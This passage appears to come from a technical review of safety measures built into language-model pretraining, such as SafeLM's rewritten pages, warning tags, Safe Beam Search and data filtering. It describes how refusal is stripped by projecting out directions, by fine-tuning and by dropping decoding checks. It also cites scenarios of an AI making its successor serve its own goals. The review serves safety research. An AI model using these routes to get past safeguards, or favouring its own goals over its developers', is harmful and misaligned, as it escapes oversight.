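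ReFAT's refusals of harmless requests are harder to explain. Merchan and colleagues found refusal rates above 20% on Llama and of 38.2% on Qwen, whereas Yu's models complied with 88% to 98% of harmless requests that sound risky. Yu's team used larger models and trained only a small number of added weights, while Merchan's team updated every weight in a much smaller model. Yu's training data also included 150 examples from the same collection as the test, which probably helped. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. The evidence for its low over-refusal rate currently comes only from the original paper.

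In a separate experiment with shorter training, adding distillation to ReFAT's objective cut refusals of harmless requests from 27.2% to 1.6%, and the model still refused 77.6% of harmful requests after one direction was projected out. But its MMLU score was 42.2%, 3.68 points below the original model's. Neither ReFAT nor distillation alone had lowered the score by more than about half a point, so the loss came from combining them.

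The same model's GSM8K score fell from 32.6% to 16.2% under scoring that required a set answer format, but only from 43.8% to 41.2% under scoring that accepted the final number in any format. Much of the larger drop therefore came from misformatted answers rather than lost mathematical ability.

### Spread or moved

In every version of the model in Merchan's study, a linear probe could still tell harmful from harmless prompts with about 99% accuracy. A model has to represent this difference somewhere to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so this isn't a fault. But it means the training objectives changed how the model uses the information to refuse, and an owner with the weights can still find that information.

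Coalson and Hong have the best evidence that training can spread refusal across several directions. Adding any one of three of their ten directions cut compliance with harmless requests below 10%, and removing all ten had little effect. A natural next step would be to give their method the test that exposed the flaw in Merchan's, a new search through every layer of the finished model that counts refusals of harmless requests at each step. Varied openings deserve the same test, because the evidence for them covers only one direction.

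Tests with a single direction can overstate or understate a model's robustness. In Merchan's shorter experiment, a model trained only on sample answers still refused 98.0% of harmful requests after one projection, more than either model trained with ReFAT's objective. Its training had not prepared it for projection, so the direction chosen for that model may have been a poor one.

On present evidence, these objectives can move refusal away from where a particular test measures it, but it is less clear that they spread it across more directions. Latent adversarial training seems to have concentrated it further. Even a real increase from 4 directions to 11 would be a modest barrier to anyone who has the weights, because projecting out even 20 directions takes little compute, as Merchan and colleagues point out.

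## SafeLM, a model given safety text throughout pretraining

Maini and colleagues built SafeLM by putting safety material into the pretraining text and keeping the ordinary next-token loss, so nothing in the training determined which heads or directions would carry a refusal. Head dropout and most objectives that act on internal features instead start from a finished chat model and give it a new loss.

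Maini and colleagues compare their approach to bringing up a child. Small children are supervised, later learn about violence and injustice from a teacher who explains them, and learn to keep away from people who mean harm. An ordinary model is trained on the raw web and then briefly trained to behave well. The comparison is loose, because a child goes through these stages in order, while SafeLM was trained on every kind of safety text from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) later varied the point at which safety interventions began.

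SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights and the architecture of SmolLM2, a small open model. It trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. The researchers trained other models of the same size on different selections of text to find out what each safety measure contributed. All the models then had the same post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples, with one exception. Models that had learned a warning tag in pretraining also trained on some tagged examples.

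### Scoring the web

The first step was to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using written rules. Each page gets the score of its most unsafe part, so a long, otherwise harmless article with one sentence urging readers to overthrow the government scores 4.

For the full corpus, the researchers used two smaller classifiers and took the higher score. One was a general language model with 7 billion weights, and the other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on the scored sample. Together, they caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher and 75% of those it had scored 3 or higher. A profanity checker of the kind developers have used to clean training data caught only 3% of the first group and 9% of the second. Llama Guard 3, a classifier designed for conversations, caught 10% and 26%.

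Taking the higher score also produced more false alarms, which the researchers accepted because they cared most about keeping harmful pages out of the safe set. Some of the models they tried made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and exposure to radiation. The reference scores came from GPT-4o-mini, so a high catch rate means agreement with that model, which may have missed some kinds of harm itself.

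### One page at each score

The table follows an illustrative page at each score through the part of the process that replaces unsafe text.

| Score | Original page | What the model reads instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Christmas counting worksheets for small children | The same page, unchanged |
| 1 | A travel blog with mild swearing and a night in a bar | Two school friends discussing the trip |
| 2 | A post recommending a share, with no disclaimer | A teacher's script about the tip and the risks of such advice |
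| 3 | A forum thread repeating a stereotype about immigrants | A textbook passage explaining the stereotype and why it is harmful |
| 4 | A post urging readers to overthrow the government | A dialogue in which one speaker refuses to help write such a post, and an article on the ethics of doing so |
| 5 | A page that threatens a woman and gives her home address | A dialogue in which one speaker refuses to find someone's address, and an article about privacy |

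Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages with scores from 1 to 3. It followed one of twelve instructions, picked at random for each page, such as to write a podcast, a school textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The instructions also required it to keep all the central ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The last rule suits next-token training, because a model trained this way learns from every sentence, with or without a warning nearby.

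The researchers repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions because early versions produced text that left out important details. Their published example still loses information from the original, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade.

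The rewritten pages came to more than 100 billion tokens, equal to about a sixth of the training budget. Maini and colleagues also found that rewriting made phrases linked to various kinds of harm much less common but did not eliminate them, as one would expect of text that explains sensitive subjects.

The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues. The speaker who refuses has to acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline, briefly explain the harm and, where possible, suggest an alternative. To vary the dialogues, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. Llama 3.1 8B then turned dialogues into articles that state the moral principle without the conversation, in the style of an educational website. The group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, locuslab's *Artifacts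 released with Safety Pretraining*, lists 14.8 million rewritten pages, 1.65 million refusal dialogues and 2.81 million moral education articles.

### A warning tag inside the text

The remaining measure in pretraining was a tag, a special token that labels the surrounding text as potentially unsafe. The researchers inserted it before each word of an unsafe text with a probability of 5%, so a text of 1,000 words received about 50 tags at random positions. Safe text received none. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR). They don't specify how they divided unsafe pages between tagging and rewriting.

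The tag needed no new loss because, as Sam and colleagues explain, it is ordinary text that the model learns to predict. The usual loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Before any tag has appeared in a text, the best prediction is therefore roughly

p(tag next) = 0.05 × p(this text is unsafe, given the words so far)

The model should give the tag a probability of 4.5% if the words so far make it 90% likely that the text is unsafe, and 0.1% if they make it only 2% likely. To predict the tag well, the model must therefore estimate at every word how likely the text is to be unsafe, so ordinary next-token training produces something like a built-in classifier.

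Sam and colleagues found a corresponding change in the model's internal activity. A linear probe on the final layer separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the safety measures began earlier in pretraining, especially when they included the tag. But predicting a warning does not stop the model from writing the next harmful sentence unless something acts on the prediction.

### Safe Beam Search

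Maini and colleagues act on it with a change to decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Ordinary beam search develops several unfinished answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search adds a check of the tag:

1. Extend each of the k unfinished answers with each of its N most probable next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, compute the probability that the next token would be the tag.
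3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the k most probable answers from the other half.

Suppose the user has asked for the email that imitates a neighbour's bank, and k is 2 and N is 4, which gives eight candidates. Four candidates begin the email, with tag probabilities of around 4%, and four begin a refusal, with tag probabilities of around 0.2%. The search discards all four emails, even if they are more probable continuations than the refusals, and continues with the two most probable refusals.

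The rule compares candidates only with one another, so if all eight begin the email, the search keeps four of them. On a harmless request, it still discards half of the candidates because of tiny differences in tag probability, and may lose the best wording. The search also takes more computing than ordinary beam search, because in this example the model has to process eight extended answers at each step instead of two.

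Sam and colleagues describe a firmer stop, in which the answer ends if the model produces the tag itself, and the system can then substitute a stock refusal. This works much like a separate output filter, except that the warning comes from the main model's own predictions.

### Results after fine-tuning on mathematics

The main test measured attack success rate (ASR) after post-training and then benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The researchers added the safety measures to the pretraining text one at a time, in the order shown here.

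| Pretraining text | ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Adding moral education | 20.0 or 23.0 |
| Full system, with tags and Safe Beam Search | About 8.4 |

The figure is uncertain because Maini and colleagues give 20.0% in their text but 23.0% in the chart of the same experiment. A second chart also shows 23.0% for safety pretraining without Safe Beam Search, so the higher figure is probably right. If so, moral education lowered the ASR by 2.1 points instead of 5.1.

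The researchers say that moral education brought the largest gain, but neither figure supports this. Rewritten pages lowered the ASR by 10.2 points compared with the safest text alone, and refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education did give the lowest ASR of the text-only versions, which may be what they meant. The moral education articles also came after the refusal dialogues from which they derive, so the experiment can't show how well the articles would have worked alone. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so a difference of two points could easily be chance.

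The overall result is more convincing. Rewriting and refusals together lowered the ASR from 43.8% to 25.1%. The models had the same kind of post-training each time, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything but the pretraining text.

### Why the safest text produced a less safe model

Training on only the safest pages raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns has not learned how to respond to them. Sam and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly concluded that removing all harmful content can leave a model with too little understanding of harm and make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

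The fraudulent email shows how this could happen. A model can learn to imitate a bank's messages to its customers from harmless pages, but it may not learn that fake ones are a common way to steal passwords. Refusal training then has to teach it both that such requests are harmful and that it should decline them, using far fewer examples than pretraining would have offered. Fine-tuning on mathematics might easily erase what the model learned so late.

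This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Keeping only pages with a score of 0 also removes mild swearing and ordinary medical or financial advice, so the model lost more than descriptions of serious harm. The classifiers also missed about 5% of unsafe pages, so the model still saw some unsafe text. The later study by Sam and colleagues strengthens the case somewhat. Of the models they tested straight after pretraining with ordinary decoding, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, so the problem exists even before fine-tuning. But their study shares several researchers, the model size and the data with the original.

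The result is compatible with the argument by Siddiqui and colleagues that controlling the training data is the most robust way to keep dangerous capabilities out of an open-weight model. ASR here measures whether a model produces harmful content, and the automatic judge doesn't check whether any instructions would work. A model that was trained on no advanced virology may comply with a request to describe how to make a pathogen but get it wrong. Filtering out specialised knowledge could therefore limit what the model can do even if it makes the model less likely to refuse.

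### The part that decoding contributes

Both the headline figure of about 8.4% and the comparison of models straight after pretraining include Safe Beam Search. In that comparison, the researchers turned harmful requests into the beginnings of texts for the models to continue, and they report 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for theirs. The next table separates the contributions, using the ASR percentages from the chart by Maini and colleagues.

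| Stage of the test | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After post-training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

Measured after fine-tuning, the total reduction in ASR was 30.5 points. Safety pretraining with ordinary decoding accounted for 15.8 points, and adding Safe Beam Search accounted for the other 14.7. Immediately after pretraining, the contributions were 15.3 and 17.2 points. About half of SafeLM's advantage therefore appears only with Safe Beam Search.

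Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses how to decode its answers, so Safe Beam Search is as easy to remove as a separate filter. Without it, fine-tuning raised the ASR from 0.7% to 23.0%, and the latter is the fair figure for safety that stays in the weights. It is about two-fifths lower than the ordinary model's 38.8%, a real improvement, but the model still complied with almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Maini and colleagues describe the increase after fine-tuning as marginal. It was 8.3 points with Safe Beam Search and 22.3 points without it.

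The 23.0% figure may not be right for a model that has learned the tag but decodes normally, because the same number appears in the step-by-step experiment for the version with moral education and no tag. It is therefore unclear from the charts whether learning the tag makes the weights safer or only helps when the search uses the tag. Sam and colleagues later tested this in their study of timing by running one tagged model with both normal decoding and the search.

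Users of a hosted model can't change the decoding, and in that setting the natural alternative is an ordinary model with a good separate filter on its output. Maini and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show that learning the tag in pretraining is better than training a classifier afterwards and running it outside the model.

The main public version of SafeLM seems to have no tag. Its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, lists scoring, rewriting and refusal training, and the file name also refers to moral education, but neither mentions the tag or Safe Beam Search. The same is true of the post-trained version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, although the group also released separate models whose names refer to tags. Someone who downloads the main version probably gets a model trained on the safety text but without the mechanism behind the headline result.

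### Learning the tag early or late

Developers could add the tag more cheaply in post-training. Maini and colleagues compared the two approaches after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The attack success rate was about 8% for their model, which had learned the tag in pretraining, and about 30% for an ordinary model that had learned it only in post-training. They conclude that late training does not remove unsafe behaviour, even when it includes the tag.

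The 22-point gap overstates the effect of timing because the models differed in other ways. The first was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral education, which lowered the ASR to about 23% without the tag, compared with 38.8% for the second model's standard pretraining. The first model was also trained on tagged examples in both stages, and the second in only one.

A rough correction is to compare each model with its own starting point. Adding the tag late cut the ASR by a little under a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while adding it early cut the ASR by almost two-thirds, from 23.0% to about 8%. The early tag still gave a much larger relative reduction, provided that both models used Safe Beam Search. But the tag may work better in a model that has also read the other safety text. Pretraining a model on standard text and tags would show whether that explains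 the difference.

### Utility and over-refusal

Safety pretraining hardly changed average scores on nine tests of general ability. The model trained on raw text scored 42.8%, the one trained only on the safest pages 42.7%, the one with rewritten pages 43.5%, and the one with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education 42.9%. Maini and colleagues therefore report no loss of general ability.

Some of the tests in this average could detect little loss of ability, because the models had almost none to lose. MMLU scores lay between 27.1% and 28.8%, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five possible answers, all the models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, which is about what guessing gives. In mathematics, the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% with raw text to 4.7% with all the safety text, a drop of about a third, though both scores are very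 low. The tests on which the models did well are more reassuring. Scores went from 76.0% to 76.4% on an easy school science test and from 77.2% to 76.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

One reason the researchers give for rewriting unsafe pages instead of deleting them is that a model trained only on safe text risks losing factual knowledge. The results also give little support to this concern. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the score was 35.2% with raw text, 34.6% with only the safest pages and 33.0% after adding the rewritten ones. General trivia may not cover the sensitive history that the rewriting was supposed to preserve, so a test on those subjects would be more informative. The effect on ASR is the stronger argument for rewriting.

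Shang and colleagues later found that SafeLM had lower utility than a standard model of the same size after both received the same safety post-training.

The researchers contradict themselves on over-refusal. They acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but report in their results that safety pretraining maintained or improved helpfulness on their set of harmless requests compared with standard pretraining. They give no over-refusal result for the version with Safe Beam Search, which had the lowest attack success rate and discards half of its candidate answers at every step.

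## When and in what form safety enters pretraining

Research on putting safety into pretraining largely began with *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which trained models with 124 million weights on text where a marker before each sentence labelled it good or bad. Text the models generated after the good marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from models with ordinary pretraining. The method also worked better than adding the same feedback later by fine-tuning.

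Later experiments differ in when the safety material begins and what it consists of. Some leave dangerous subjects out of the training text altogether.

### Starting at once or waiting

Sam and colleagues tested whether SafeLM's safety text would work better if it started later in pretraining. They kept SafeLM's 1.7 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens. One model had the safety text from the start. Two others trained only on safe web text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens before the safety text was added, and another trained only on safe text throughout. They ran the experiment with and without the warning tag, gave all the models the same post-training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K.

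With ordinary decoding, the models that began safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after post-training. Timing made the clearest difference after fine-tuning on mathematics. For that test, the researchers' main text lists a start at about 20% as the best, but their chart caption lists 0% or 20%. The case for delaying safety training is therefore weakest in this test, which matters most for durability.

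With Safe Beam Search, which discards the candidate answers most likely to lead to the warning tag, starting at 0% worked best at all three stages. Sam and colleagues suggest that the search depends on accurate tag probabilities, which a model estimates better after training with the tag throughout pretraining. The exception was jailbreaks that a program had optimised against each model. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these better under Safe Beam Search, while timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding.

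The table gives average scores on seven tests of ordinary ability. The last two columns separate TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, from the other six.

| Start of safety text | Share of pretraining that included it | Average utility (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Average of the other six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
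| Never | None | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues report that introducing safety text earlier in pretraining mildly benefits ability. Most of that benefit comes from TriviaQA, and without it the four models are less than a point apart. Maini's team had found a slightly lower TriviaQA score after adding rewritten pages, so the gain may not be reliable. It is safer to conclude only that early safety text did no visible harm to ability at this model size.

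Early starts didn't make the models much more cautious either. With ordinary decoding, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied with slightly more harmless requests. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

### Timing or quantity

A model that starts earlier also trains on more safety text, as the second column of the table shows. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that timing must matter as well as quantity, because their main effects are "not monotonic", meaning that more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model.

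The reply rules out only the simplest alternative, in which more safety text is always better. Safety might instead improve with the amount of such text up to a point and then decline, perhaps because the model gets too little practice with ordinary writing. A model that saw safety text during 80% of its training could then be safer than one that saw it during 100% or none, even if timing had no effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give every model the same number of safety tokens, packed more densely into the shorter periods.

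The design also does not test whether the effects of early safety text last through the rest of pretraining, because every model that received such text was still training on it when pretraining ended. A model that received it only early in pretraining would provide that test.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled the quantity of data, though they used text about music instead of safety. They pretrained small models, mostly with 135 million weights, on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In one experiment, every model trained on the same music text once, and only the share placed in pretraining varied. A larger share made the model worse at predicting music text immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning.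 They conclude that the best split puts some of the data in pretraining and some in post-training.

In another experiment, every model post-trained on music until it stopped improving. Early exposure made almost no difference to the scores at that point, but the models that had it forgot less during the chemistry training. Maini's models likewise looked equally safe until the researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics.

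Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model represent an ability in specialised features, which later training disturbs less. Their results are good evidence that when a model learns something can affect how long the model retains it. But predicting text about music is a different skill from refusing a request, and comparing pretraining with post-training can't show whether safety text should start 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining.

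### What a cleaner separation shows

Linear probes separated safe from unsafe web pages most cleanly in the models that had safety text from the start, especially with the warning tag. The tag explains much of this result, so it isn't necessarily a sign of deeper or more durable safety. The probes' labels came from GPT-4o-mini's safety scores for web pages, and Maini's team used the same kind of scores to decide which pages were unsafe. A model that learns to predict the tag therefore learns almost the same distinction that the probes measure.

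Clean separation also doesn't mean that refusal is hard to remove, as Merchan's probes showed. Sam's results suggest the same. Starting at 0% of pretraining gave the cleanest separation, but it was not clearly the safest option after fine-tuning on mathematics when the models decoded normally. The researchers measured separation before this fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the separation survived.

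### Safety judgements between sentences

The warning tag can appear anywhere in an unsafe text, including before the harmful passage. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, replaced it with safety verdicts throughout the text, a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divided each document into segments of about 100 words, breaking at the end of a sentence where possible. A small classifier judged each segment, and they inserted its verdict into the text as "safe", or as "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, they added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

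A model trained this way generates safety verdicts along with its text, using ordinary decoding. If it began the email that imitates a neighbour's bank, it might write a few sentences, label them unsafe and stop.

The main models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers also put verdicts into the post-training examples, including a verdict on the user's request at the start of each answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under two attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the first few characters of the model's answer. In the second, a program optimises a string of text to add to the request. The last two columns show the second attack's results on two sets of requests.

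| Stage with verdicts | Attacker starts the answer | Optimised text, DirectHarm4 | Optimised text, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Verdicts in pretraining did not help without matching post-training. Li and colleagues explain that the model doesn't carry the habit over because the two kinds of training text are so different. Post-training alone brought most of the improvement, and adding verdicts in pretraining then cut the remaining successes by two-fifths to four-fifths. This comparison has the same weakness as Sam's, because the model with verdicts in both stages also trained on far more of them.

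The model pretrained on verdicts caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model that saw verdicts only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. Pretraining on verdicts improved judgment at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion weights. However, models without it also improved quickly as they grew, so Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in the later part of pretraining.

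That would reduce the added computing time, which goes mainly to preparing the data. Processing 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and at the same rate 10 trillion tokens would take 320,000 hours. The model lost little ability, averaging 46.8% on six general tests compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model, and it complied with slightly more harmless requests.

How well the habit survived fine-tuning depended on who controlled the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues assumed a hosted model whose users submit their own fine-tuning data. The provider mixes in about 30 of the original post-training examples and makes every answer begin with the marker that opens a verdict. With both measures, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 7% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them.

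The weights contain the habit of judging, but its durability under harmful fine-tuning came almost entirely from measures that the owner of an open-weight model can leave out. The researchers describe open-weight fine-tuning as an unsolved problem for their method. Adding a short hint about the next segment to each verdict made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but didn't solve the problem.

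### Text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed how the training text describes AI. The web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model acting as an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions, so the researchers tested whether better examples would improve its behavior.

Researchers used language models to write millions of documents, including news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the roughly 550 billion tokens used to train another model, which had 6.9 billion weights. The researchers also trained three models for comparison, one on the ordinary text, one on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and one on ordinary text with added stories of AI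 behaving badly.

The test consisted of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with good examples 9%. Bad examples raised the rate to 51%. Many of the documents described the same situations as the questions, but the good examples lowered the rate about as much, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

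After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates still differed greatly, at 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with good examples. The questions test which action the model picks for an AI in a story-like situation, so the result doesn't show that the model would refuse a user's harmful request. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over a long task.

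For this kind of behaviour, adding good examples late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout, contrary to what the case for early safety training suggests. The rate after post-training was 15.2% when the researchers added the examples only at the very end, during an extra billion tokens of training. It was 13.2% when they included the examples throughout, although that model trained on about eleven times as many tokens of them.

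Adding the safety examples late saves computing time because a developer can start from an existing base model instead of repeating pretraining. Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 4 points when the examples ran throughout pretraining and by 2 points when they came late. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much of these drops was due to chance.

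Tice and colleagues report that the effect persisted through harmless further training. But the effect did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. So the good examples seem to have shaped the models' default behavior without making it hard to overturn.

### A stronger model as editor and judge

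In the methods so far, the model still learns by predicting the next token of a fixed text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) changed that too with Self-Improving Pretraining, described in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. The method splits a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A stronger, finished model can rewrite those tokens, and it also judges several candidate continuations, which may include the original, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the continuations judged better.

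The developer leaves the opening of the page unchanged, even if it is unsafe, so the model trains on examples of unsafe text followed by a safe continuation. Rewriting the whole page would not provide these examples.

The researchers first applied the method to a Llama model with 1.4 billion weights that had finished ordinary pretraining. Its average score on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1, where higher is safer, and its average on general tests rose from 47.6 to 49.1. On a set of plainly unsafe prompts, however, the score rose only from 39.5 to 49.0.

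Training the same design from scratch gave a safety score of 97.5, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining. But predicting the rewritten text in the ordinary way already gave 96.7, so the judge added very little safety in this setting. It improved the quality of the writing much more.

Some models scored high on safety but produced very poor writing. One version trained on its own attempts without a judge reached 99.5 on safety while producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. The ordinary model trained from scratch scored higher on safety than the original Llama model, but a judge preferred its writing only 1.3% of the time.

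Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, especially when the model has to write its own attempts. Their best safety result for the existing Llama model used 16 attempts for every opening, and the judge had to score them all. They argue that such methods will become more attractive as computing power grows and new text runs short. The models were tested straight after this training, so the scores are evidence that the method makes a model safer at first, but not that the safety lasts.

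### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, rather than teaching the model about harm, so that it would have little dangerous knowledge to withhold.

The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

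O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, while the post-training safeguards quickly failed.

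This resistance is far stronger than that of any refusal training described so far, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. The set of documents and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

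Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters more now that many models can search the web.

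Two later findings suggest that filtering pretraining data could become more effective. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with pretraining steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights.

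### Absent knowledge and trained restraint

Maini's team found that training on only the safest text made a model less safe. This doesn't contradict O'Brien's results, because O'Brien's team tested whether a model knew certain facts, while Maini's tested whether it would comply with a harmful request.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what each behaviour requires. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, so a developer can remove most of that text. Going along with a harmful request needs no particular facts, so a model that has learned to follow instructions can still try to do it.

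The distinction also explains why harmless fine-tuning weakened Maini's models but not O'Brien's. A model with trained restraint can still do the harmful thing, and further training on mathematics can weaken that restraint without teaching the model anything dangerous. If a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, training on mathematics won't restore it, and someone has to supply it through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

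Filtering the pretraining data can therefore do little to stop a model from writing a fraudulent bank email. The model only needs to know how banks address their customers and how to write a polite letter, and no developer would want to remove either. For harms of this kind, the only protection that can be trained into the weights is restraint, where the model is able to do the task but declines.

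Li and colleagues tested whether a model could rebuild missing knowledge from harmless facts, a concern Siddiqui's team also raised. They used models with 135 million weights and an invented world of drugs and effects. They classed it as harmless to say that a particular drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but as harmful to name a drug when someone asked for one that would cause heart failure.

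Researchers removed all the training text that named a harmful effect and then a drug that causes it, but the models could still work out the drug by reversing what they had learned about side effects. They gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time when an attacker started the reply for them, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings instead of removing it led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0% respectively.

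Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall came from test questions about the side effects that the researchers had removed, though the loss would still affect patients who asked such questions. When the researchers restored the side effects and added safety verdicts to the text, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%.

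The invented world is much simpler than biology, where getting from harmless facts to a working weapon takes many more steps than reversing a sentence. Researchers don't know how much a real model could reconstruct. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but also notes that researchers have not yet established which training text leads to which capabilities.

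## Independent tests of whether pretrained safety lasts

Most of the evidence that SafeLM's safety lasts comes from the team that built it, but two other groups have since tested the released models. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned them, and Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues applied projection to them in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025). Both groups also tested models that got their safety only in post-training. That kind of safety fades when a model trains on harmless data, and knowing why makes both groups' results easier to interpret.

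### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that post-training mostly changes how a reply begins, an explanation that both Maini's and Shang's teams cite. When they gave Llama-2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, before any post-training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model learns from ordinary pretraining that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

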